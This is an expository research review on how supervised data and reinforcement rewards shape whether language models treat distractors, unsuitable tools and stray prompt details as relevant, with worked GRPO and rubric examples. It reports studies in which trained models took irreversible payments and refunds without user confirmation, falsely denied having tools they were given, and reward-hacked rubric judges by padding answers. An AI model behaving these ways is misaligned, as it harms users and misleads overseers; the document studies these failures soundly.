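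The theory suggests that the number of distractors matters as well as their share. Suppose that a filter takes 10,000 more bits to describe than using everything, never drops a needed fact, and saves 5 bits on each problem with a distractor. The filter becomes worthwhile after 2,000 such problems, which the model will have seen after 50,000 problems if 4% have a distractor, or after 10,000 if 20% do. A very large collection with a low share of distractors could therefore teach filtering as well as a small one with a high share. The roughly 400 problems with an unneeded condition in GSM8K's training set might be too few on their own but enough as part of a larger mixture.

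Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model already contains some of the structure a complex rule needs, so learning the rule takes fewer additional bits and less data. A base model has read many documents in which much of the text doesn't matter for what comes next, so it may already be good at filtering out irrelevant text before fine-tuning starts.

Fine-tuning on prompts without distractors (q = 0) would then put little pressure on that filter, because the filtering policy does worse than the use-all policy only by e, the share of problems in which it wrongly drops a needed fact. Training would barely weaken a filter that makes this mistake in one problem in a thousand, but the pressure would be clear if the rate were one in ten. The argument is therefore most plausible for models that start with a poor filter.

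### One base rate or several

Both illustrations also assume that a single base rate applies to all prompts, but a model can learn different rates for different formats and topics. For example, a training set might be half arithmetic, with distractors in 2% of problems, and half questions with search results, with distractors in 80%. Overall, 41% of prompts have a distractor, and a model limited to one policy would do better to filter everywhere. A model that can tell the halves apart does even better by using every number in the arithmetic and filtering the search results. Adding more search results with distractors would then not teach it to filter arithmetic problems.

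Marty and colleagues saw networks learn to use cues of this kind. In another version of the digit task, each image came from one of several sources and carried a small watermark from a set used only by that source. The watermarks predicted the answer better than the digit's shape did, but to use them a network had to memorise many patterns. Networks relied on the digit's shape when trained on moderate amounts of data and switched to the watermarks when trained on more. The format of a prompt is usually much easier to recognise than a set of random watermarks, so a language model should need less data to learn to treat exam questions and search results differently.

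This leaves open what the model does with a prompt that matches neither. A dental hygienist's question about boiling an egg is short and self-contained, like a word problem, but it also contains personal details, like an ordinary chat. The training loss on arithmetic and search results doesn't determine which policy the model applies to this question. Whether a policy learned from training exercises carries over to everyday requests therefore depends on how models generalise, not on base rates alone.

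### When using the context is the easier solution

Training could create the habit, not just leave it uncorrected, if using the supplied material were the easier way to lower the loss. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, published in August 2026, tests a related idea with small models trained from scratch. Each training prompt contained worked examples of a rule followed by a new case, and only the answer to the new case counted towards the loss. A model could work out the rule from the examples or store it in its parameters.

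The study used four kinds of task. Two involved transforming strings of binary digits or letters, such as by reversing them. The other two were digit-by-digit arithmetic that keeps only the last digit of each result, and a cipher that shifts every digit by the same amount. After training, the researchers gave each model examples that consistently followed either the correct rule or a wrong one. A model that has stored the rule should do about equally well with both, so the gap between the two scores measures how much it depends on the examples in the prompt.

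With binary strings and letters, the gap grew steadily as the training prompts contained more examples, and accuracy with misleading examples fell towards chance. The gap hardly changed in the arithmetic task, and in the cipher task it changed only at the longest prompts. For binary strings, the result held when every model got the same 128 examples at test time, so it was caused by what the models had learned, not by the length of the test prompt.

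The researchers attribute the difference to how easy each solution was to learn. Their rough measure of difficulty was the average size of the gradient, which determines how training changes the model's parameters. As examples were added, gradient size fell significantly in the two tasks where dependence grew, but not in the other two. This fits the explanation, though there were only four tasks and gradient size is an indirect measure of difficulty.

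Dependence on the examples also grew more in larger models. This doesn't contradict the prediction that capable models learn to filter, because the training prompts contained no misleading or irrelevant examples (q was zero in the two-policy comparison), so relying on them was never a mistake. The study measures context reliance, not the presumption of relevance, so it supports only the more general claim that training can make a model depend on supplied material when that is the easier solution.

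Another experiment in the same paper is closer to a test of distractors. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models on exam questions, each preceded by eight documents. Models trained only with documents that supported the right answer were later tested with eight documents from an unrelated field, such as law documents before a health question. At every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, their accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of what it was with no documents. Training only on relevant documents had not made the models easy to distract in this way. This fits the Bayesian account, because a document's being on the wrong subject is very strong evidence that it isn't needed, which could outweigh even a strong prior expectation that it is. An extra number in a word problem usually concerns the same people and objects as the rest, so the evidence that it isn't needed is much weaker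 and the base rate should matter more.

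## Experiments that change the supervised data

Researchers have varied how much unneeded material appears in training data involving tools, word problems, long documents and worked examples. Most of them wanted to build better models, but their comparisons also test whether training tasks lead assistants to assume that every detail in a prompt matters.

### Declining to call a tool

An assistant's *tools* are programs it can run, such as a currency converter. The prompt describes each tool and lists its parameters, which are the values the assistant must supply to call it, such as the amount to convert. *Irrelevance detection* means declining to call a tool when none of the tools in the prompt can fulfill the request. A model that fails at this may be assuming that a tool is relevant because the prompt includes it.

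In *Hammer*, Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small models on 60,000 examples of tool calls and found that as the models got better at making calls, they got worse at irrelevance detection. The researchers took 7,500 examples from the same collection, deleted the right tool from each, and made "no call" the correct response.

They then varied the share of these examples in training sets of 10,000 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A larger share improved irrelevance detection but lowered accuracy on requests that did need a call, and the best overall score came at about 10%. The total stayed the same, so the mix of examples caused the change. But the trade-off suggests that the new examples mainly lowered the model's overall tendency to call tools (its prior odds, in terms of Bayes' rule) and did less to improve how it judged from each request whether a call was needed.

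### Training without near misses

In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) traced a similar loss to a gap in the training data. They built EffectWorld, a simulated office with 18 tools for e-mail, calendars, contacts and to-do lists, and generated 5,976 correct solutions to office tasks. They added about 15,000 examples from three public tool-use collections to these. Most of their experiments used Qwen3-4B, an assistant with 4 billion parameters. They trained only an *adapter*, a small set of parameters added to the model, and left the model's own parameters unchanged.

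The first training set taught the model not to call tools. The original Qwen3-4B called a tool on all 400 simple programming-style prompts from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark. After training, it answered 374 of them without a call, and in 255 of those replies it denied having access to the tool it had been given. The public collections contained many stock refusals of this kind, and about 16% of all training examples began without a tool call. The trained model still solved over 99% of new office tasks, so a developer who tested it only on office work would have missed the problem.

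Kovalenko and Redchych then removed 1,751 public examples with stock refusals and limited the number that opened without a tool call, while keeping the total at about 21,000. A model trained on this cleaned set again called a tool on all 400 prompts. However, it was worse at irrelevance detection, declining 180 (75.0%) of the benchmark's 240 prompts with only unsuitable tools, compared with 213 (88.8%) for the original model.

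All 14,999 public examples in the cleaned set contained a tool call. Some office exercises needed no tool, but none of the tools available in them looked suitable. The training data therefore included no *near misses*, tools on the right topic that can't do what the user wants. On the benchmark, the model called such tools, using one for the internal rate of return when the user wanted the external rate, and a mortgage calculator when the user wanted compound interest.

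To find out which examples would restore the lost ability, the researchers tried two changes to the cleaned set. In one, they replaced a tenth of the office tasks with tasks that lacked a necessary tool, so the right response was to say the tool was missing. In the other, they replaced 1,500 public examples with near misses, which were public requests with all their tools replaced by one to three others on a similar topic. The researchers gave the original model 6,000 of these prompts. It declined 3,831, and they used 1,500 of those refusals as the responses to imitate.

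| Training of Qwen3-4B | Irrelevance detection | Accuracy when a call is needed | Unconfirmed payments, cancellations and refunds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 88.8% | 88.0% | 7 |
| Uncleaned set | 95.8% | 31.4% | 37 |
| Cleaned set | 75.0% | 84.8% | 24 |
| Cleaned set with missing tools | 75.0% | 87.0% | 42 |
| Cleaned set with near misses | 89.6% | 86.7% | 64 |

The uncleaned set scored high only because the model refused almost everything. Missing tools did not change irrelevance detection on these prompts, and lowered it from 74.4% to 66.4% on a second group of prompts, contributed by users. Near misses returned irrelevance detection on the first group to its original level and slightly raised accuracy on prompts that needed a call, avoiding the trade-off in *Hammer*. On the user-contributed prompts, near misses brought irrelevance detection up to only 77.6%, compared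 with 81.1% for the original model.

The near-miss result is good evidence that the near-miss examples caused the difference, because the two training sets differ in only 1,500 of about 21,000 examples. It is weaker evidence that such examples can teach a new skill. Their responses came from the original model, which already declined those requests, so the examples may only have prevented the rest of the training from weakening that behavior.

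The last column of the table counts the irreversible actions a model took without the user's confirmation in 547 online-shopping tasks, whose tools never appeared in training. The count rose from 24 with the cleaned set to 64 with near misses. Kovalenko and Redchych suggest that contrasting "this tool fits, so call it" with "this tool doesn't fit, so decline" sharpened the model's decision to call a tool and made it less likely to ask the user first.

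The same cleaned set had very different effects on other models. Irrelevance detection fell from 81.2% to 35.4% on Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model from the same family, but barely changed on Falcon3-3B (34.6% to 34.2%). On a fourth model, Phi-4-mini, it fell from 87.5% to 73.8% after the researchers adjusted for calls that the original version had written in the wrong format.

The two Qwen results fit the earlier prediction that training without distractors does more harm to models that are already poor at ignoring them. Falcon3-3B fits less well, since it began as the worst at ignoring distractors but got no worse. Perhaps its developers had already trained it on data with few near misses, so it had little of this ability left to lose.

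In a further experiment, the researchers took the model trained on the cleaned set and trained it further on 996 pairs of responses, each with a correct call and a stock refusal to avoid. Irrelevance detection dropped to 36.2%, compared with 77.5% for a copy given the same amount of extra training without the pairs. The refusal was wrong in every pair, so the model learned to avoid refusing in general.

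### Tools whose blanks the request can fill

Models are especially likely to call a tool that almost fits the request when the request contains everything needed to call it. *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation Store. The only available tool checks Nintendo Switch games, but it takes a game title and a region, and the request supplies both.

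The researchers built 5,050 cases like this from 101 tool templates and tested them on five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. When they paired requests with random tools, the models called the tool in at most 0.16% of cases. When the request could fill the tool's blanks, the rate was between 10.5% and 41.9%. The rate reached 90.4% for one model when the tool had four more blanks and the request included matching details.

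When the researchers replaced a single blank with one that the request couldn't fill, wrong calls by Qwen3-8B fell from 53.4% to 23.2%, so the match between details and blanks was a cause of the wrong calls. Shared wording doesn't explain the effect. Moving four of the user's details into the tool's description left fewer blanks and made the tool's wording more like the request's, but the model's wrong calls fell from 83.1% to 57.1%.

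Liu and colleagues call this tendency *structural alignment bias*. A plausible explanation is that training examples almost always pair fillable blanks with the right tool, so the model learns to treat fillable blanks as strong evidence that a tool is right. The study doesn't establish this, because it doesn't separate the effects of pretraining from those of training on tool use.

It does show that further training can reduce the tendency. Training an adapter for Qwen3-8B on correct refusals cut wrong calls from 30.4% to 1.4% on templates not used in the training. The researchers counted only wrong calls in this comparison, so the model may simply have become reluctant to call any tool. Putting one complete example of a correct refusal in the prompt, without any training, raised wrong calls to 63.7%. The researchers suspect that the model responded more to the example's structure, a tool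 with a matching request, than to the refusal.

### Word problems with extra quantities

Liu and colleagues point out that an irrelevant tool changes what the model should do, from calling a tool to declining to call one, while irrelevant text leaves the correct response unchanged. Experiments with irrelevant text are therefore closer to the original argument about unneeded facts.

The most direct experiment is in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*. A program generates word problems from a network of quantities, such as the numbers of different shops on a university's campuses. Some quantities are given and others depend on them. The program then adds quantities that the solution doesn't need. Some of these are calculated from quantities that it does need, which makes them harder to dismiss than an unrelated remark about the weather.

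The researchers trained copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on 30,000 problems each. The copies differed in how many distractors their training problems contained. A solution counted as correct only if every step was right. The training problems took up to 15 steps, and the longer test problems took 16 to 22.

| Distractors in training | Up to 15 steps, no distractors | Up to 15 steps, distractors | 16–22 steps, no distractors | 16–22 steps, distractors |
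| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82.0% | 35.9% | 17.1% | 13.2% |
| Few | 67.3% | 64.8% | 7.1% | 6.9% |
| More | 69.4% | 65.8% | 10.0% | 7.2% |
| Many | 82.3% | 78.0% | 19.9% | 18.6% |
| Mixed levels | 78.1% | 73.2% | 15.6% | 15.3% |

The copy trained without distractors and the copy trained with many were equally good at ordinary problems of up to 15 steps. On problems with distractors, the copy trained without them scored 42 points lower. This is strong evidence for the argument, at least for problems of this kind, because that copy had learned to solve the problems but did badly when they included unneeded quantities.

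Most of the model's errors were not arithmetic slips. On problems with distractors, it chose the right set of quantities and connections only 41.3% of the time. The rest of the time, it used something it didn't need or left out something it did. The study doesn't separate these two mistakes, so it doesn't show how often the model was trying to use everything.

The copies trained with a small or moderate number of distractors did worse on ordinary problems than the copy trained with none. Base rates alone don't predict this, and the paper doesn't explain it. In MATH and GSM8K, 4% to 6% of problems have an unneeded condition, and the paper doesn't test shares that low. Training on a mixture of problems with and without distractors worked almost as well as training with distractors in every problem (70.0% against 73.2%).

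An earlier study, *Cutting Through the Noise* (Anantheswaran, Gupta and colleagues, 2024), gives weaker support. It added irrelevant numbers to existing problems, such as the weight of the bags in a question about how many bags a shop has, to build a collection called ProbleMathic. The study trained three models on either the original or the altered problems. When the models were tested on simple altered problems, training on the altered set raised the accuracy of Llama-2 7B from 42.6% to 50.8% and that of Mistral 7B from 36.1% to 50.8%, but the accuracy of Llama-2 13B fell from 62.3% to 60.7%.

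The test had only about 60 simple problems, so that last difference amounts to a single problem. Training on both kinds together removed most of the gain for the two smaller models, unlike in the larger study. The solutions to the altered problems also identified the irrelevant information before any calculation, so the models may have learned from being told what to ignore, not just from seeing problems that contained it.

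### Finding a fact in a long document

In *Generalizing From Short to Long*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested simpler distractors. They trained versions of Llama 2 to find an identification code in a long text, a common test known as a needle in a haystack. One version got only general chat data. Three others got the same data plus 800 retrieval examples. For one of the three, the examples contained only the sentences with the codes. For the other two, those sentences were placed in unrelated essays, totaling about 1,000 tokens for one version and about 64,000 for the other.

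The version trained only on the relevant sentences got worse as the researchers added distracting text, and they suggest that it had learned a shortcut. The version trained with 1,000 tokens of essays stayed above 90% accuracy in texts of up to 32,000 tokens. The one trained with 64,000 tokens was almost perfect.

Training with a little irrelevant text therefore prepared the model for much more of it. However, the test used essays from the same source as the training examples. The training prompts also differed in length between versions, so practice at searching longer texts could account for part of the improvement. Training on examples without essays appears to have taught the model less here, but it still helped compared with general chat data alone.

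A model can miss a code without treating the essays as relevant, so this experiment is better evidence about how easily models are distracted than about whether they assume every detail matters.

### Worked examples that always help

In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) varied how useful the examples in training prompts were. They trained adapters for four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, mostly on translation from English. Each training prompt had up to five sentences with their translations, followed by a new sentence to translate. One version of each model got random examples, and another got the examples most similar to the new sentence.

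Models trained with random examples learned to translate without relying on the examples in the prompt. Their accuracy barely rose when a test prompt contained a very similar sentence, and on such prompts they did worse than models trained with no examples. Models trained with similar examples made good use of close matches but were usually less accurate when there were none.

Some of these models also copied translations from examples instead of translating the sentence they were given. A Qwen model asked to translate a sentence about adverse reactions in clinical trials into Lithuanian repeated the translation of an example about the amount of lactose in a tablet. Another model was given a sentence about the Iraq Study Group and repeated the Tamil translation of a sentence about a riot in an Iraqi prison.

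Malu and colleagues describe the increase in copying as mild and inconsistent. They measured it by attaching the wrong translations to the examples, which is unlike ordinary use. The change in accuracy is better evidence. In one variation, every training sentence had a correctly translated paraphrase available as an example. Models trained this way did far worse when the examples in a test prompt were unrelated.

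A mixture of random and similar examples worked well across the whole range. Half of the training prompts had only random examples, a quarter had only similar ones, and the rest had one similar example among random ones. The researchers also added some paraphrases. The results fit the base-rate account, since models came to rely on examples that usually helped and to ignore those that usually didn't. But a translated sentence is an explicit demonstration of the task, and a model might treat a stray personal detail differently.

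### How far a lesson spreads

In EffectWorld, training a model to make a particular distinction helped only in similar cases. Training Qwen3-4B on examples with a missing tool raised its success from 19% to 58% when the user asked for a reply to someone who had never written, where the message to reply to was also missing. The same examples didn't help when a tool was present but unsuitable.

The habit of asking for confirmation was similarly narrow. A model that had learned to ask before deleting an office event often spent money in the shop without asking. Kovalenko and Redchych suspected that it had tied the habit to the names of the office tools. They added a description of each tool's effects and renamed the office tools in a third of the office examples. Unconfirmed actions fell only from 24 to 19, which was not statistically significant. Lin and colleagues had seen a similar dependence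 on names in an existing model, which did much worse when they replaced tool and parameter names with random strings, although the descriptions still contained all the necessary information.

On word problems with distractors, the copy of Llama trained with many distractors solved 78.0% of problems as long as those it was trained on, but only 18.6% of longer ones. It also solved only 19.9% of longer problems without distractors, so length was the main obstacle. Its accuracy on longer problems was too low to show whether it could still ignore unneeded quantities.

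General tendencies to act or not to act spread much further than these distinctions did. The stock refusals in the uncleaned set stopped Qwen3-4B from calling tools on almost every simple benchmark prompt, including those with tools it had never seen. The examples with missing tools had an even more extreme effect on Falcon3-3B. Its average fell from 6.2 calls per task to 0.01 in the shopping tasks, almost all of which required tools.

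The presumption of relevance could be a general readiness to use whatever the prompt supplies, in which case it might spread from word problems to conversation as easily as refusing spread from one set of tools to another. It could also be a judgement about extra numbers in arithmetic, which may go no further than word problems. None of these studies trained a model on exercises and then tested it on everyday requests with irrelevant details, so they can't show which it is.

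### From small models to current assistants

All the models trained in these experiments had between 1 and 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading assistants probably have. Size may matter, since training on the cleaned set lowered irrelevance detection by 46 points in Qwen3-1.7B but only 14 in Qwen3-4B. Two models are too few to establish a trend, though.

Liu and colleagues found no such benefit from size among models they had not retrained. With one extra blank to fill, Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters wrongly called the tool in 60.4%, 53.4%, 60.4% and 62.2% of cases. Letting a model reason before it answered helped more than size did, lowering the 14-billion-parameter model's rate from 50.8% to 29.2% on a smaller sample. Current assistants usually reason before answering, so experiments without reasoning may overstate how often they make this mistake.

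Experiments that use adapters could exaggerate the damage from clean data. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, models trained with adapters on problems without distractors did much worse on problems with them than models whose parameters were all trained. But Kovalenko and Redchych cite evidence that adapters cause less forgetting than full training, so full training on their cleaned set might have destroyed even more of Qwen3-4B's ability to decline. They also trained each of their main models only once, so some of the smaller differences between training sets could be due to chance.

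Qwen3-4B was already an assistant before this training, and it declined 88.8% of the prompts with unsuitable tools. Its developers had evidently either taught it to do so or preserved an ability it already had. A company that trains on millions of varied examples may include many near misses, and the EffectWorld results suggest that a fairly small share can be enough. The experiments show that leaving out near misses can create the problem in small models, but they don't show that the makers of today's leading assistants left them out.

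## What rewards pay for

What a model learns from reinforcement learning depends on what earns a high score. A high score may go to a correct final answer, a response that meets most items on a checklist, or a response that annotators prefer or a reward model rates highly.

### Scoring a group of attempts

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the widely used method, mentioned earlier, that compares a group of responses to the same question. It has four steps:

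1. The model writes a group of attempts, say eight.
2. Each attempt gets a reward. With an outcome reward, this is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. The result is the attempt's *advantage*.
4. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. It also limits the size of each change and penalises the model for drifting too far from a frozen copy of itself.

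In symbols, the advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose two of the eight attempts succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each success has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage is +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly.

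If all eight attempts earn the same reward, there are no differences in reward to learn from. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that such a group adds almost nothing to training, however many of its attempts were wrong. *MDP-GRPO* (2026), which trains models to follow several instructions at once, adds a small constant to the standard deviation, which also prevents division by zero when all the rewards are equal.

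### What an outcome reward can and cannot separate

When a word problem needs all its numbers, a model that uses every number does the same calculation as one that selects only the needed numbers. Suppose a model makes eight attempts, four with each approach, and one attempt of each kind contains an arithmetic slip. The six right answers each have an advantage of +0.58 and the two wrong ones −1.73, so the average advantage for each approach is zero. Training therefore favours careful arithmetic but doesn't favour either approach.

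Rewards can discourage a model from using every detail when a problem contains a distractor. In the kiwi problem from *GSM-Symbolic*, an attempt that subtracts the five small kiwis gets a reward of 0, while one that ignores their size gets 1. If six attempts subtract them and two don't, the advantages are −0.58 and +1.73 respectively, so training pushes the model towards ignoring the remark about size.

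That correction depends on the model getting the problem right at least occasionally, so a model that always subtracts the small kiwis gets no correction from this problem. If the model ignores the remark in a quarter of its attempts, about 90% of groups of eight attempts will contain both right and wrong answers, compared with only about 8% if it ignores the remark in one attempt in a hundred.

Supervised training, by contrast, can strongly correct a confident model even when distractors are rare. This suggests that outcome rewards are better at strengthening a model's existing ability to ignore distractors than at creating it.

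An outcome reward can also favour using every fact in the prompt if a model that tries to select the relevant ones sometimes drops one the answer needs, as in the two-policy comparison.

### Training that removes refusals

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested a related effect with problems that lack a necessary fact. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, they trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. A right answer earned a reward of 1, while a wrong answer or a refusal earned 0.

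All the training problems had answers, so a refusal never earned a reward and a guess occasionally did. Training cut refusals of unanswerable questions by more than 80% in some cases. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards.

The researchers then had a model rewrite some training problems to make them unanswerable, usually by deleting a condition or making it vague. Only a refusal earned a reward of 1 on these problems. The table compares training on answerable problems alone with training on data that included 10% unanswerable problems.

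| Model | Refused unanswerable word problems | Refused unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy on GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

For three of the models, the 10% mixture more than reversed the loss. The smallest model needed 30% before it refused reliably, and a 1% share had little effect on any of them. This fits the idea that a reward can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes occurs, since a model that almost never refuses is seldom rewarded for refusing. Shi and colleagues used an older algorithm that compares each attempt with a learned estimate of its reward instead of with a group of other attempts, but it also needs some successful attempts to learn from.

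The unanswerable training examples were all mathematical, yet the models also began refusing unanswerable factual questions. This is some evidence that a habit learned from exercises can spread to other kinds of prompt. However, the study didn't test the models on factual questions that had answers, so some models may have started refusing factual questions too readily. On mathematics, where it tested both answerable and unanswerable questions, most losses of accuracy were five points or less.

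This parallels the argument about distractors but doesn't test it directly. Shi and colleagues' training encouraged something like the schoolchildren's belief that every problem has a solution, but their experiment didn't test for the belief that every number must be used. A model could become very good at noticing missing facts and still use irrelevant ones, for example by subtracting the small kiwis.

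The incentives also differ, because a refusal on an answerable problem always scores worse than a right answer, while a capable model loses little or no reward by selecting only the facts it needs. The large drop in refusals therefore doesn't imply an equally large rise in the use of irrelevant facts.

### Rewarding the right source

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, January 2026) describes a more direct experiment, which trained models on prompts that did contain distractors. The paper introduced NoisyInstruct, a training set built from questions in mathematics, programming, science, conversation and other areas. Some prompts contain only the question, while others add a distractor, a useful hint, or both. The distractors are unrelated documents, unrelated chats, or *hard negatives*, which look relevant but don't help.

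The researchers trained three models, with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters, in three ways. In supervised training, the models imitated responses that included both the answer and the useful information. In reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, another model judged whether the final answer was right. The third method added a *rationale-aware reward* for copying or paraphrasing the useful information into a marked part of the reasoning, which a judge compared with the correct source.

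These are some of the scores, out of 100, for the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, on tests with unrelated documents in the prompt:

| Test | No further training | Supervised | Outcome reward | Outcome and rationale-aware reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions needing web search (SealQA) | 40.3 | 18.2 | 33.3 | 37.6 |
| Questions combining several documents (MuSiQue) | 60.4 | 28.7 | 58.6 | 63.2 |
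| Reasoning puzzles (BBEH-Mini) | 20.3 | 9.6 | 15.9 | 33.4 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 18.7 | 11.3 | 27.7 | 28.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 22.5 | 10.8 | 31.1 | 32.5 |
| Customer service with tools (TauBench retail) | 32.5 | 31.3 | 41.2 | 39.5 |

Supervised training lowered this model's score on all eleven tests with unrelated documents. The outcome reward raised five scores and lowered six. Adding the rationale-aware reward produced a higher score than the outcome reward alone on nine tests, the same score on one and a lower score on one. The paper reports an average of 55.5 for the combined rewards and says this is a harmonic mean, but the harmonic mean of the eleven scores is about 45, so the individual scores are a better guide.

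The pattern was similar across the experiment's 99 comparisons (three models, three kinds of distractor and eleven tests). Supervised training lowered the score in 83 of them. The outcome reward raised it in 61 and lowered it in 37. Adding the rationale-aware reward produced a higher score than the outcome reward alone in 73 and a lower one in 22. But on the largest model, with unrelated chats as the distractor, adding it lowered six of the eleven scores.

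Lee and colleagues explain the limits of the outcome reward much as the worked examples above do. It gives nothing for a wrong answer, whether the model lacked the knowledge or was misled by a distractor, and full reward for a right answer, even if the model ignored the useful source and answered from memory. The rationale-aware reward adds information about which source the model used. During training with it, the share of reasoning misled by distractors fell.

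The poor results of supervised training don't show that examples with distractors are harmful, and earlier experiments found that they can help a great deal. Lee and colleagues attribute the poor results to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training damages abilities a model already had. They didn't train copies of the models on the same questions without distractors, so their experiment compares training methods but doesn't isolate the effect of the distractors. It also doesn't show how much of the outcome reward's benefit came from practice with distractors and how much from further practice at reasoning.

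The rationale-aware reward is also hard to use on everyday requests because someone has to identify the useful information in advance. For a question about boiling an egg, that information isn't in the prompt.

### Checklists and rubrics

Many requests have no single right answer for a program to check. Developers increasingly break such requests into separate requirements and reward a response for each one it meets. Researchers call the list a checklist or a rubric, and another model usually writes it.

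*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) created a checklist for each of 130,000 requests from WildChat. Small models wrote responses of varying quality to each request, and a larger model listed the ways a response could fail, as yes/no questions with weights from 0 to 100. A judge then scored pairs of new responses on each question, and the weighted totals determined which response in each pair to prefer in DPO training.

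In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO with rubrics of 7 to 20 items to train a model on medical and scientific questions. In one version of the method, the reward is the total weight of the items a response satisfies divided by the total weight of all the items. Essential items have a weight of 1.0, important items 0.7, optional items 0.3, and items about mistakes to avoid 0.9.

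A stray remark could become one of these items. Take the dental hygienist who has two cats, is moving to Leeds and wants to know how long to boil an egg. Suppose a model writes this rubric:

- The response gives a boiling time (essential, 1.0).
- The time produces a soft yolk (essential, 1.0).
- The response takes the user's move to Leeds into account (optional, 0.3).

A reply of "about six minutes" scores 2.0 / 2.3 = 0.87, while one that adds the remark about packing an egg timer for Leeds scores 1.

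GRPO magnifies this small difference. If all eight replies give the right time but only two mention Leeds, those two get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58, the same as if two replies had been right and six wrong. This happens because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the effect of the item's low weight. When all the replies do equally well on the essential items, an optional item alone can determine the direction of training.

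Adding one item to the rubric can reverse the result. Suppose the new item, with a weight of 0.9, is that the response avoids information the user doesn't need. The plain reply now scores 2.9 / 3.2 = 0.91. A reply that mentions Leeds satisfies the item about Leeds but fails the new one, so it scores 2.3 / 3.2 = 0.72. The two replies that mention Leeds now each have an advantage of −1.73.

Some developers reward responses for staying relevant. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* added to every checklist a requirement that responses address the request without unnecessary or off-topic information, and gave it the maximum weight. Early versions of its models had sometimes written an overview of the response instead of the response itself.

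### Which details become items

The egg rubric is invented, and a competent model writing one would probably leave out Leeds. Nobody appears to have counted how often real rubrics reward using irrelevant details from the prompt. Published instructions for writing rubrics somewhat encourage this, but they also include safeguards against it.

*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) asks a model for an "exhaustive" checklist but tells it to leave out anything that isn't essential to a correct response. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has several models write checklists for the same question and another model merge them. The merging model removes items unrelated to the question and keeps only those that most of the checklists support, so a stray remark would affect the final checklist only if it misled most of the models that wrote the originals.

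The guidelines in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) have fewer obvious safeguards. They tell writers to split compound requirements into separate items, and one example item is that the response "mentions that George Washington served two terms". They also suggest that the model under test should fail about half of the items. A writer trying to reach that target might require details that good answers usually leave out, although the guidelines don't recommend this.

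How a rubric is checked can also affect what training rewards. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) has a model write a separate checklist for each constraint in a prompt and tells it to ignore the prompt's other requirements. This makes each constraint easier to verify, but no single check can detect that a response has given a minor constraint too much space.

The source of the rubric items may provide some protection against rewarding attention to irrelevant details. Gunjal and colleagues' rubric writer works from a reference answer, so a remark in the prompt that a good reference answer ignores is less likely to become an item. *CM2* (2026), which uses checklists to train models that call tools over several turns, bases its items on what the model is supposed to do in each turn, so using an unsuitable tool from the prompt should seldom earn credit.

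A rubric written from the prompt alone may depend more on what the user happened to mention. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *RubricBench* that automated judges were about 27 percentage points more accurate at choosing the better of two responses when they used rubrics written by people rather than by models. The models could check explicit instructions but often missed implicit requirements, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. A rubric writer with this weakness would more easily turn a stated detail into a rubric item than work out an unstated need.

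### More credit for adding than for leaving out

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that rubrics favour adding material. The paper classifies 12,956 items from rubrics for 500 prompts. Items that reward a response for containing something had 90.2% of the total weight, compared with 8.6% for items that require the judge to check that a claim is true or that something is absent. In HealthBench, a set of medical rubrics written by physicians, the split was less extreme, at 76.1% to 22.5%.

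The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with rubrics like these and a fairly reliable judge. Three stronger models compared the responses from before and after training. When given the rubric, they chose the trained model's response for 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they chose the original model's response for 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while relevance fell by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

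One would expect this if training rewarded the model for adding material and seldom penalized it for adding too much. But Mahmoud and colleagues describe the evidence as correlational, because they didn't train another model on rubrics with a different balance. The irrelevant material could also have been general medical information rather than details from the prompt. The experiment is therefore evidence of a tendency to include too much, which is broader than assuming that every detail in a prompt matters.

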